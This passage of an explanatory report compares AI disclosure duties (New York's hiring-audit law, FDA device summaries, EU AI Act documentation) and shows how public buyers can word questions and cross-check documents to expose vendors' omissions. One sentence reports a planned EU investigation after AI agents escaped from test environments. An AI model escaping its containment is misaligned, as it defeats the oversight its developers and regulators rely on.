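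In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published findings on the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. Those who suspected a problem might not have reached the right office, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline were misdirected.

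The fines range from $500 to $1,500, and each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. The fines could therefore add up, but only if the city detects the violations.

### When the regulator gets more than the public

A company that sells an AI medical device in the United States has less freedom to decide that the rules don't apply to it. Most such devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. The company sends evidence to the agency, and the public can read a much shorter summary.

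*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) examined the summaries for 1,012 devices. The researchers gave each summary up to 17 points for describing things such as the training data, the clinical study and the device's performance. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figure. Scores rose by an average of 0.88 points after the FDA and other regulators issued voluntary guiding principles in 2021, though other changes over the same period could also have contributed.

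Information about patients was particularly scarce. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered 691 devices, and the summaries for 660 of them (95.5%) lacked demographic information. A hospital that serves mostly elderly patients would struggle to tell from these summaries whether the maker had tested the device on elderly people.

The FDA may have seen far more evidence than the summaries contain, so clearance gives a hospital some assurance that someone looked at it. But clearance gives little help in judging whether the device suits the hospital's own patients, so the hospital has to ask the maker for the missing figures.

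### Who gets what in the European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that release new general-purpose models to prepare one set of documentation for regulators and another for companies that build the models into their own products. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission.

| Information | Regulators | Companies building on the model | Public |
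|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | On request | Yes | Not required |
| Type and origin of training data | On request | Yes | Summary of content |
| Computing power and energy used in training | On request | Not required | Not required |
| Safety evaluations of the most capable models | Yes | Not required | Summary in some cases |

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two sets of documentation unless their models are among the most capable. The Act presumes that a model is in that group if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

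Under these rules, a vendor that builds on a covered model in Europe is entitled to information about the type and origin of the data behind it, so the vendor has less excuse for not knowing. But a city that buys the finished product usually has no such right and must ask the vendor for the information. The developer also does not have to share its safety results with the vendor.

Most large developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, which again leaves room for judgement. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. Under its framework, no update is necessary if a model's capabilities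 haven't materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model is at least about as safe as before. A company preparing its own risk assessment could therefore rely on a report that is months old.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents escaped from test environments. Those investigations would concern how the companies contain their models more than whether their documentation is complete. There is little public evidence about the documentation, partly because outsiders can't read most of it. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

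### Which features of a duty matter

Each of these duties leaves a different opening for omissions.

| Duty | Who sets the contents? | Who gets the details? | Who first decides whether it applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state sets the topics, and the developer writes its own framework | The public, with redactions; the state gets incident reports | The developer |
| Local Law 144 | The city | Job applicants and the public | The employer |
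| Public summaries of medical devices | The FDA sets broad requirements, and the maker writes the summary | The FDA gets much more than the public | Mostly the FDA |
| EU model documentation | The EU | Mostly regulators and companies building on the model | The developer, using thresholds in the Act |

Letting companies decide whether a disclosure duty applies to them seems to do the most damage, because it makes every other requirement hard to enforce. New York's law specified a precise calculation and a penalty, but outsiders couldn't tell which employers had to publish. SB 53 has a milder version of this problem, because its duties depend on how much computing power went into a model, which most developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index don't disclose. A simple remedy would be to require everyone in a broad group to file either the disclosure or a signed statement explaining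 why the duty doesn't apply. Anyone who wrongly claimed to be exempt would then have made a false statement instead of just leaving information out.

A fixed form makes gaps visible. If California required developers to publish a rating for each type of catastrophic risk, or explain why they had not, nobody would need to argue about whether OpenAI had promised to publish one. According to Gallagher, the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength. This is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a weaker objection to requiring developers to state which tests they ran, what they found and what they concluded, since they can still answer those questions when the tests change.

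The duty should also name a recipient who needs the information and can act on it. A regulator can demand the full file and keep trade secrets confidential, so a company may disclose more to the regulator than it would publish. But little of that file may reach a buyer, as the medical summaries show. The EU's package for companies that build on a model is more useful here, because those companies can compare it with the products they are developing.

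Penalties matter only if someone is likely to detect the omission. Gallagher points out that a fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. Larger fines would help, but they wouldn't have helped New York's regulator find the cases it overlooked. Under SB 53, the Attorney General will also find it hard to prove that a company broke a promise full of phrases like "as appropriate".

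None of this evidence comes from an experiment, and the four duties differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. As Matthews and Postlewaite showed, requiring sellers to publish every result they have, without requiring them to test, may lead them to avoid testing. New York's law guards against this by requiring the audit as well as its publication.

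## How should a question be worded so that an empty answer shows?

A city buying transcription software can choose its own questions, even though it can't change what California requires developers to publish. A well-worded question specifies which fact the city needs, precisely enough that anyone can see whether the answer contains it.

Psychologists have run experiments on how wording affects what people admit and on how easily listeners miss an evasion. None of these experiments tested companies answering in writing, where a vendor may have days to draft its reply, several people may edit it, and a lawyer may read it. The experiments are a reasonable guide to writing questions, but nobody knows how large the effects would be in a real purchase.

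### Presuming that there is a problem

*Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) compared three ways of asking about the same subject. Someone about to rent an apartment can ask the landlord, "How are the neighbors?", which mentions no problem. "The neighbors are quiet, right?" assumes there is no problem, and "How noisy are the neighbors?" assumes there is one.

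In the second of the four studies, 101 people recruited at an American business school each played a hiring manager at a consulting firm. They had read that staff had filed 162 complaints since the firm settled a lawsuit over workplace abuse, and they earned an extra dollar if the candidate accepted the job. A trained assistant played the candidate and began by mentioning the firm's past trouble. The assistant then either asked what the current culture was like, suggested that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit, or asked how many there had been.

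In the third study, participants sold a used iPod online that had frozen twice and lost all its music. Sellers received 5% of the price. The buyer, in fact a computer script, asked "What can you tell me about it?", "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" or "What problems does it have?" In the first and fourth studies, online participants imagined a job interview and typed answers about their own work habits.

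| Study and problem | Admitted it when the question mentioned no problem | Admitted it when the question presumed none | Admitted it when the question presumed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misused sick days, gossip or personal email (900 people) | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| 2. Staff complaints (101 people) | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| 3. Faulty iPod (219 people) | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |
| 4. Personal email or social media at work (500 people in the whole study) | 1.1% | 6.8% | 29.7% |
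| 4. Online gaming at work | 1.1% (same group) | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Much of the increase in disclosure came from naming the subject. In the iPod sale, even the question that presumed no problem raised disclosure from 8% to 61%. For gossip in the first study, the two presumptions worked equally well.

General questions left people free to talk about something else. Of the iPod sellers who were asked a general question, 93% mentioned at least one good feature, compared with 23% of those who were asked what problems the iPod had. Hiring managers who were asked the general question mentioned free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays". The managers rated their own honesty about the same whichever question they got, so a vendor that gives a promotional answer to a broad question may sincerely believe it has answered.

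Minson and colleagues think wording matters because people draw conclusions about the asker from it. Someone who asks "What problems does it have?" seems to know that such devices break and likely to persist. The sellers' ratings of the buyer fit this explanation, but the evidence is better for knowledge than for persistence. Questions that mentioned problems raised independent ratings of the sellers' honesty by 0.88 points on a five-point scale, and the buyer's apparent knowledge statistically accounted for 0.38 of that. Apparent assertiveness accounted for only 0.11 of the 0.92-point gain from presuming a problem. The sellers rated the buyer after answering, so admitting a fault may have influenced their ratings.

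If the explanation is right, a standard questionnaire has a weakness because a vendor that receives the same form from hundreds of agencies can't tell how much any one of them knows. A question that mentions emergency calls and the exact version on offer suggests a better-informed reader. In *How to Phrase Your Questions When You Need Honest Answers*, two of the same researchers, Yip and Schweitzer (2025), advise people to gather facts before they ask anything. The insurance fraud investigators they had interviewed spoke to witnesses and searched databases before questioning a claimant.

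In the fourth study, a question presuming that someone used work time for personal email raised disclosure, but one presuming that they played online games produced almost no admissions, probably because few people did. The gaming question also annoyed participants, who gave the interviewer an average of 3.77 on a combined scale of warmth and competence, compared with 4.85 after the general question.

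A buyer's question should therefore presume a problem only when that problem almost certainly exists. Every transcriber handles some dialect worst, and every chatbot gives some wrong answers, so asking for the worst result shouldn't offend a vendor. For rarer problems, such as security breaches, the buyer can ask how many there have been and invite the vendor to write "0". In a supplementary test, Minson and colleagues asked 203 students about 23 kinds of risky or unethical behaviour. Students asked how many times they had done each thing admitted to an average of 5.89 of the 23, compared with 3.95 for those asked the "you haven't, have you?" version.

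The researchers couldn't check whether those admissions were true, and a question's presumption can create false memories. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, a question that mentioned a non-existent barn led some people to recall seeing one. A vendor working from test records should be less suggestible. In the second and third studies, the researchers had supplied the problem, so they knew the admissions were true.

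Wording a question so that it presumes a problem may not be enough on its own. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet includes such a question: "What conditions does the model perform poorly under?" Kuehnert and colleagues report one vendor's reply, that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That reply names no conditions and would be true of almost any software.

### Lies, misleading truths and answers to other questions

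*Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports two negotiation studies, one with 80 people and the other with 74 pairs, in which direct questions sharply reduced lies by omission but may have increased outright lies. In one simulation, sellers of a computer with a faulty hard drive never disclosed the fault to buyers who didn't ask about it.

A buyer who gets answers in writing and checks some of them should usually prefer the direct question. Readers often don't notice when a figure is missing, whereas the vendor's own records could expose a false one. However, a buyer who believes a false figure may be worse off than one who notices that a figure is missing.

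Many sellers can mislead a buyer without lying. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) studies "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked, "Has this car ever had problems?" Half the participants could either admit the problem or claim that there had never been one. The other half could either admit it or reply, truthfully, that the car drove smoothly and had started the week before in freezing weather.

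Of the participants who could palter, or mislead with a true statement, 71% did, while 55% of those who could lie did. Lying gave an 80% chance of winning a dollar, compared with 60% for paltering, but participants considered lying less ethical. Each person had only two replies to choose from, so the percentages don't show how often vendors palter when they can write their own answers.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other research, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors said on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page about who collected the paper's data, that she wasn't involved in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth didn't know.

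The reply about freezing weather works because the buyer's question was vague. Had the buyer asked how many times the car had failed to start in the past year, only a number would have answered the question, and the true number was two. A specific question also makes evasion riskier for the seller. Rogers and colleagues found that people judged a misleading truth more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the seller volunteered it.

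Speakers can also answer a different question without listeners noticing. According to Harvard Magazine's *Todd Rogers studies how people dodge questions without being detected* (2012), Rogers and his colleague Michael Norton recorded a speaker answering a question about universal healthcare. They then paired the same answer with questions about universal healthcare, illegal drug use and the war on terror, and showed each version to a separate group.

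In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) report that listeners can miss a dodge when the speaker answers a similar question. They suggest that listeners are busy judging the speaker and don't check whether the answer fits the question. In another of their studies, people rated speakers who fluently answered a similar question more highly than speakers who haltingly answered the actual one. But people notice dodges easily when told to look for them, according to Rogers in Pacific Standard's *Great Debate*.

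One FactSheet vendor, asked about performance, reported how much time its product saved. This answers a similar question, and an evaluator scoring the general quality of a bid could easily give it credit. A better scoring sheet would repeat each question beside its answer and have the evaluator mark whether the requested fact is there before judging whether it is good news. Dodges may be less effective on paper than in speech, because a reader can look back at the question.

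### Rules for writing the question

The FactSheet template groups about 35 questions into boxes. The box on training data contains four, so a vendor can answer only the easiest one and the box will still look full. If each important fact has its own box, a missing answer is visible.

First, the question should assume that a problem exists. A vendor can answer "Does the software work well for all callers?" with a yes, but must name a group and give a number to answer "Which group of callers has the highest word error rate, and what is that rate?"

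When there are several results, the buyer should ask for all of them and for the number of results. A request for "results by dialect" lets a vendor that tested six dialects send only its best four. If the buyer asks how many dialects the vendor tested and what the rate was for each, the vendor must either write "six", which shows that two rates are missing, or lie by writing "four".

The vendor should also label each answer with one of the five statuses. Some vendors left the FactSheet's question about responsible AI strategy blank, supplied a broken link or wrote that the work was "in progress", so a buyer couldn't tell what existed. Dye's work implies that a buyer needs to distinguish vendors that never tested from those hiding a bad result. The labels make this distinction only if the vendor has to add something to each.

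| Answer status | What the vendor must add | How a vendor could misuse the label |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and reported | The result and how the vendor obtained it | Reporting one test out of several |
| Tested and withheld | What the test covered, its date and the reason for withholding the result | Calling every unwelcome result confidential |
| Not tested | Whether the vendor will run the test before the buyer signs | Ignoring informal trials that went badly |
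| Not known | The name of the company that does know | Claiming ignorance of something the vendor could measure itself |
| Not applicable | The feature of the product that makes the question irrelevant | Relying on a setting that the customer can change |

The buyer should define "tested" to include pilots, customer trials and informal checks. Otherwise, a vendor could run a small trial, dislike the result and truthfully write "not tested" because it never held a formal evaluation.

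A question about test results should specify the version that the buyer will receive and ask when the vendor ran the test. Otherwise, the vendor can answer with last year's accuracy score. Rogers and colleagues describe a negotiator who does something similar. He expects flat sales next year but, when asked about next year, replies that sales have grown for ten years.

The metric, dataset, sample size and test conditions belong in the same answer, because each is hard to interpret without the others. If a chatbot answered 18 of 20 test questions correctly, its score is 90%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. With 900 correct out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%. Even with the larger sample, the score applies only to similar questions. A transcriber tested on studio recordings may do much worse on a shouted call from a roadside. The City of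 San José's *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems* also requires vendors to specify whether they calculated their performance figures on the model's training data, which would inflate the results.

The buyer should then ask what the vendor tested but did not report: "How many other accuracy tests have you run on this version, and what did each one cover?" The vendor can answer this without revealing its results. If it writes "none" and a former customer later mentions a failed pilot, the buyer will know that answer was false.

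Finally, the questionnaire should tell vendors that the buyer will check some answers, and how. Minson and colleagues describe an earlier survey experiment by Hanmer, Banks and White in which people who expected the researchers to verify their answers admitted more often that they had not voted. The city could write, "We will run your product on 200 of our own recordings and compare the results with your answer." It should include this warning only if it intends to run the test, since vendors talk to one another and would soon learn that the warning was false.

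### Three FactSheet answers, rewritten

Kuehnert and colleagues quote short extracts from completed forms, so each original question below is the most likely match in the published template. The product details are invented.

The answer "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" was probably given to the question "What is your current level of performance on these metrics?" Suppose the product is a chatbot for residents. From this answer, the city can't know who wrote the test questions, how many there were, who judged the replies, which version the vendor tested or how the vendor counted refusals. If the chatbot refused 200 of 1,000 questions and answered 720 of the other 800 correctly, the vendor could truthfully report that 90% of its answers were accurate, even though only 72% of the questions got a correct answer.

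A better question would be:

> In your latest accuracy test of the version we would receive, how many questions did the chatbot answer wrongly, how many did it refuse, and how many were there in total? Give the version, the test date, the source of the questions and the rule for judging an answer correct. How many other accuracy tests have you run on this version, and what did each cover? Give an answer status for each part.

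If the vendor replies only that its testing was "rigorous" or "proprietary", the city can ask for ten of the wrong answers and the questions that produced them. A vendor that ran the test should be able to find these quickly. It can remove personal details and share the examples without revealing how the product works. If it can't produce any, the city should treat the 90% figure as unsupported and score the product as untested.

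A single box in the template covers both "What data was used?" and whether the vendor obtained all of it legally and with a licence. The answer, "Diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", names no dataset. "Open-source" may mean only that anyone can download the data, not that the licence allows commercial use. "Diverse" could refer to languages, subjects or websites. It is also unclear whether the vendor chose the data or is describing what another company used to train the underlying model.

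The rewritten question separates what the vendor must know from what it may not:

> Name the underlying model, its version and its developer. How many datasets did your own company use to train or adapt the product? List each one with its source, the dates it covers and its licence. Which of the languages spoken by our residents has the least data? If only the developer knows, write "not known" and name a document or contact we can consult.

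If the reply is still general, the follow-up should ask for so little that refusing looks odd: "Name the largest dataset that your company added. If you added none, write 0." An answer of 0 is complete, and the city can then take its other questions to the developer. If the vendor did add data, it can no longer blame the developer for not answering.

One vendor said it managed bias through a "mandatory human review process," probably in reply to the question "How is bias managed effectively?" Because that wording assumes the vendor manages bias effectively, the vendor can describe a procedure without saying whether it works. The answer leaves open whether the reviewers work for the vendor or the city, whether they see every output, and what they look for. If they are city employees, the vendor has also passed the cost of the safeguard to its customer.

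Suppose the product helps staff sort applications for housing aid. The city could ask:

> Which group of applicants has the highest error rate? Give the rates for that group and for all applicants, before and after human review, with the number of cases and the test date. Who employs the reviewers? How many of the outputs they reviewed in the past 12 months did they change?

If the last number is low, such as 12 outputs changed out of 1,000, the software may be very accurate, or the reviewers may approve almost everything they see. If the vendor describes the procedure again without giving figures, the city can ask for the reviewers' written instructions and the result of any test that gave them outputs known to be wrong. A vendor that has never run such a test should mark the answer "not tested", and the city shouldn't count human review as evidence that the product treats applicants fairly.

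### Will hard questions make vendors less open?

One agency in the FactSheet study got a candid answer because the vendor trusted it not to trap them. A list of questions that presume failure could destroy that trust, particularly if the vendor expects competitors to read its answers. The experiments can't rule this out. In the mock job interviews, managers rated the candidate about equally whichever question they got, but they were strangers who met once, and Minson and colleagues acknowledge that assertive questions could cause more resentment in a longer relationship.

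Vague questions can also damage the buyer's relationship with the vendor later. Rogers and colleagues found that when people discover that a true statement misled them, they judge it about as harshly as a lie, while the person who made it considers it much more honest than a lie. A city that discovers a 24% error rate after signing will probably feel cheated by a vendor that believes it answered every question.

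Most of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it could set their products apart and prevent sales to agencies the products didn't suit. Vendors outside the GovAI Coalition may be less supportive, but a company with good results would plausibly want questions that competitors with bad results can't answer in generalities.

A precise question can still be friendly. Yip and Schweitzer recommend building rapport first and accepting that some information is confidential, as long as the other person says so. The city could explain why each fact matters and promise that an answer of "not tested" will lead to a discussion about testing instead of automatic rejection. It could also offer a confidential way to share withheld results, after checking what its public-records law allows.

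Detailed questions can place a serious burden on small vendors. Measuring error rates for every group and listing every dataset could take them weeks, while a large competitor would hand the form to its compliance department. If only large companies can complete the questionnaire, the buyer might get fewer bids without learning much about the remaining bidders.

The best remedy is to ask fewer questions and rank them by materiality. For each one, the buyer should write down in advance an answer that would change its decision. If it can't think of one, it should drop the question or save it for later. A city buying transcription software for its emergency line might produce this list:

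| Question | Answer that would change the decision | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| What is the word error rate for the dialect with the worst result? | Above a limit the city has set | Every bidder |
| How often does the software get street addresses wrong? | More often than the city's current method | Every bidder |
| What does the dispatcher see when the software is unsure of a word? | Nothing, because the software deletes it | Every bidder |
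| Will the vendor keep our recordings or train on them? | Yes, with no way to refuse | Every bidder |
| Which other accuracy tests has the vendor run on this version? | A failed trial on emergency calls | Every bidder |
| Which datasets did the vendor add? | None of them includes telephone audio | Finalists |
| How much energy did training use? | None that the city can think of | Drop |

Asking questions in two stages saves work. If 12 vendors each answer 35 questions, they write 420 answers for the city to read. If all 12 answer five questions and three finalists each answer 15 more, the total is 105. The most material questions have to come in the first round because that is when the city eliminates most of the bidders. The city can also accept an existing report in place of a new answer if the vendor gives the page where the fact appears.

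A short list makes the buyer more likely to overlook a problem it has never heard of. Minson and colleagues point out that general questions still help here, though they seldom produce an admission. The city can end with one: "What else do you know about this product that would probably change a reasonable buyer's decision?" It should require a written reply even if the answer is "nothing", because a vendor that knows about the 24% error rate would then have to disclose it or deny that it matters.

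## How can a reviewer find missing information by comparing documents?

A vendor that knows about a 24% error rate can write "nothing" when a city asks what else it should know. To catch the omission, the city needs evidence from outside the vendor's answers. Some of that evidence is public, in the vendor's older documents, its competitors' reports and records of AI failures. The method for using it comes from financial auditing.

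### The completeness check

Suppose a shop's accounts list 100 sales. An auditor who looks for the delivery notes for ten of them may discover that one sale never happened. But checking all 100 would not reveal a 101st sale that the shop left out. To find that one, the auditor has to start with the delivery notes and look for each in the accounts.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States, makes the same point in *AS 2315*, its standard on sampling. According to the standard, an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones, and should select from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, the auditor might sample shipping documents to look for unrecorded sales, or the company's later payments to look for unrecorded purchases.

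The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, separates a company's claim that its recorded transactions occurred from its claim that the record is complete. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence only from inside the company. It also doesn't let auditors support a conclusion about the company's controls just by asking its staff.

In the transcription example, a city official might ask for the test log behind the vendor's 6% error rate. If the log confirms the figure, the claim is true, but the official still doesn't know how well the software handles dialects. To check for completeness, the official could take a memo in which another city explains why it abandoned a trial of the software, and see whether the vendor's answers mention that trial.

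Checking a document's claims is easier than checking for omissions, because the document supplies the claims, while a reviewer looking for omissions has to find outside evidence to compare with it. A warehouse should have a delivery note for every shipment, but nobody keeps a full public record of AI tests or failures. Comparing an AI document with outside evidence can therefore reveal omissions, but it can't establish that none remain.

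### Tracing 307 incidents into company filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, applied this method to the reports that listed companies file for investors. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, and matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the incidents. For each incident, the researchers searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months.

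The result depends heavily on what counts as a mention. Each row below adds a looser standard to the one above it.

| What counts as mentioning an incident | Incidents mentioned | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| The filing identifies the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Or it reports a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 7 | 2.3% |
| Or it warns in general terms about both the technology and the type of harm | 91 | 29.6% |
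| Or it warns in general terms about either one | 285 | 92.8% |

The filings for 278 incidents contained only generic risk language, and for 194 of those, the language matched the technology or the harm but not both. A reader searching for warnings about AI would find them in most of the filings, but would seldom learn that an incident had occurred.

The seven incidents that appeared mostly involved large costs or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment connected with Cruise, its self-driving car business. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors was among the seven.

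*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 company filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The study counted what the filings contain, so it can't show which incidents they leave out, and the rise may not mean that companies have become much more open.

Chincholikar and Chawla caution that their findings don't show that any incident was legally material or that any company broke disclosure rules. Securities filings aren't meant to be incident registers, and no general American rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. A chatbot error that harmed one user may matter a lot to someone buying that chatbot but very little to Alphabet's investors. The sample also excludes private companies and incidents that never reached the press, so 1.3% isn't a disclosure rate for AI failures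 in general.

The count seems fairly reliable. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as unmentioned and found no mentions that their searches had missed. If the searches had missed 7.2% of such cases, a sample of 40 would still include none of them about one time in 20, so a few mentions could remain undiscovered. The legal category is less reliable, because a second coder classified all three of its incidents differently. The researchers therefore treat seven as an upper bound.

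A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), compared 1,901 incidents with corporate disclosures. It counted an incident as covered if the company had disclosed the relevant type of risk, and acknowledged that closer text matching would reduce the number covered. A buyer checking a vendor's documents this way should decide beforehand what a mention must include, such as the product, the date and what went wrong. Otherwise a sentence about "possible inaccuracies" could pass for disclosure of a failed trial.

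### Six comparisons a reviewer can make

Reviewers can compare a document with several kinds of outside material, and these differ in how strongly they suggest that the missing fact exists.

| Compare the document with | What this can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A published checklist | Subjects and details that are missing | Whether the developer has the information |
| The developer's promises | Information it said it would publish | Omissions that a vague promise allows |
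| The previous version | Tests and figures that have disappeared | Anything the developer never published |
| Competitors' documents | Information that similar companies can publish | Gaps that the whole industry shares |
| Incident databases | Failures that became public | Unreported failures, or how often failures happen |
| Supplier lists | Companies or models the document doesn't name | How well those suppliers' products work |

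A good checklist can reveal gaps that a reader wouldn't think to look for. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's dangerous chemical or biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria include the number of test questions, the exact model version, how human experts performed, and what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion. At most 23 criteria apply to one test because some are alternatives, such as those for answers graded by people and those for answers graded by software.

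Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. No report met the other seven, such as including an example question from a benchmark. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3 and five of 19 for Gemini.

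These reports were among the most detailed available in spring 2025, and the developers published them before STREAM existed. Two analysts independently scored the reporting for most tests. All three researchers then settled disagreements, and the companies could object before the scores became final.

The Gemini report left out human experts' scores, which made its results look less worrying. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how capable it was. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model had outperformed them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

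STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test is good, so a developer could meet every criterion with a poorly designed benchmark. It also covers only one kind of test on one subject. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to keep sensitive details secret by showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from it. A reviewer should treat such a statement as a partial answer, since someone outside the company has seen the missing material.

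A reviewer can also use a developer's own promises as a checklist, if they are specific enough. McCaslin and colleagues quote two from 2025. OpenAI said it would publish the scope of its testing, capability evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deciding to release a model. The reviewer can look for each of these items in a system card. Anthropic said it would release "key information" about evaluation and deployment, excluding sensitive details, which leaves Anthropic to decide what is key. Even a detailed framework can leave room for disagreement, as the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers showed.

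A reviewer can list every test and figure in the old version of a document, then mark each one as kept, changed or missing in the new version. A figure that has disappeared since the previous version, as AI21 Labs' training compute did, is stronger evidence of selective omission than the absence of an item on a checklist.

A developer may drop a test for good reasons, for example because every recent model gets nearly full marks. The reviewer can ask the developer for the current result or, if it no longer runs the test, why it stopped. Saving copies helps because companies edit web pages. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source linked in their index.

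Competitors' documents show what a company could reasonably publish. All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory procedures. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error but left out the human experts' score. OpenAI and Anthropic both included that score, without a labelled margin of error. Each company could probably have supplied what it left out, since a competitor did.

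Comparing a developer's results with those from the organisation that created the test can be just as revealing. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the test's creator, later ran its harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's system card would have missed this improvement. This doesn't look like concealment, because OpenAI stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report.

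Incident databases come closest to the auditor's delivery notes, because they start from events instead of what the company chose to write. The AI Incident Database includes "alleged" harms and near misses, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so an entry is a reason to question the vendor, not proof of a fault. Entries can also be added late. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 109 entries added between February and April 2026, some of which concerned events from other months.

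Comparing vendors by their number of incidents is a mistake. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures involving AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes information. Vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible, so a vendor with ten entries may be more open than one with none, and no more dangerous. If a search finds no entries for a small transcription vendor that newspapers never write about, that is very weak evidence that the vendor has had no incidents.

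Many vendors also publish a list of the outside companies that process their customers' data, though the list may cover the whole company without showing which supplier serves which product. If the transcription vendor describes "our speech model" but its list includes a large AI developer, the city can ask what that developer supplies. Once the city knows the underlying model, it can read that model's system card and search for incidents under its name. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they examined relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If an agent's vendor names no model, one of those three families is a reasonable guess, but only the vendor can confirm which version it uses.

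### Estimating what neither list contains

Comparing two incomplete lists can suggest how much is missing from both. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 failures of a product in an incident database and 15 in complaints from other customers, and six appear in both. The reviewer then knows of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures.

Six of the 15 complaints, or 40%, are also in the database. If the complaints are a fair sample of all the failures, the database contains about 40% of the total. Its 20 failures therefore imply a total of 20 / 0.4 = 50. The same calculation in one step is:

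estimated total = (number in list A × number in list B) / number in both = 20 × 15 / 6 = 50

That leaves about 21 failures in neither list. Ecologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, and epidemiologists now use it to estimate how many cases of a disease their records miss.

With so few incidents, the estimate is very rough. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which used the method on two patient databases, gives an adjusted formula that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here the estimate is 21 × 16 / 7 − 1 = 47. The usual 95% range is about 27 to 67, although the reviewer already knows the total is at least 29.

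The same study lists four conditions for the method to work. The population must be clearly defined, and the researcher must be able to match cases reliably. The lists must be independent of each other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given list. Lists of AI incidents often fail the last two conditions, which usually makes the estimate too low.

Suppose the product has had 50 failures, but both lists draw on the same newspapers. Ten failures might then appear in both lists instead of six, and the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The lists contain 25 different failures between them, so the reviewer would conclude that only five are missing, when the real number is 25. The lists look nearly complete because their common source increases the overlap.

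Epidemiologists regularly face this problem. *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden*, a study of norovirus outbreaks from seafood in England, reports that its lists were likely to overlap too much because the same environmental health officers might notify several organisations. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, showed that estimates can be seriously biased when one source refers people directly to another. A reviewer who compared an incident database with a customer group's complaints would have the same problem if the group also reported incidents to the database.

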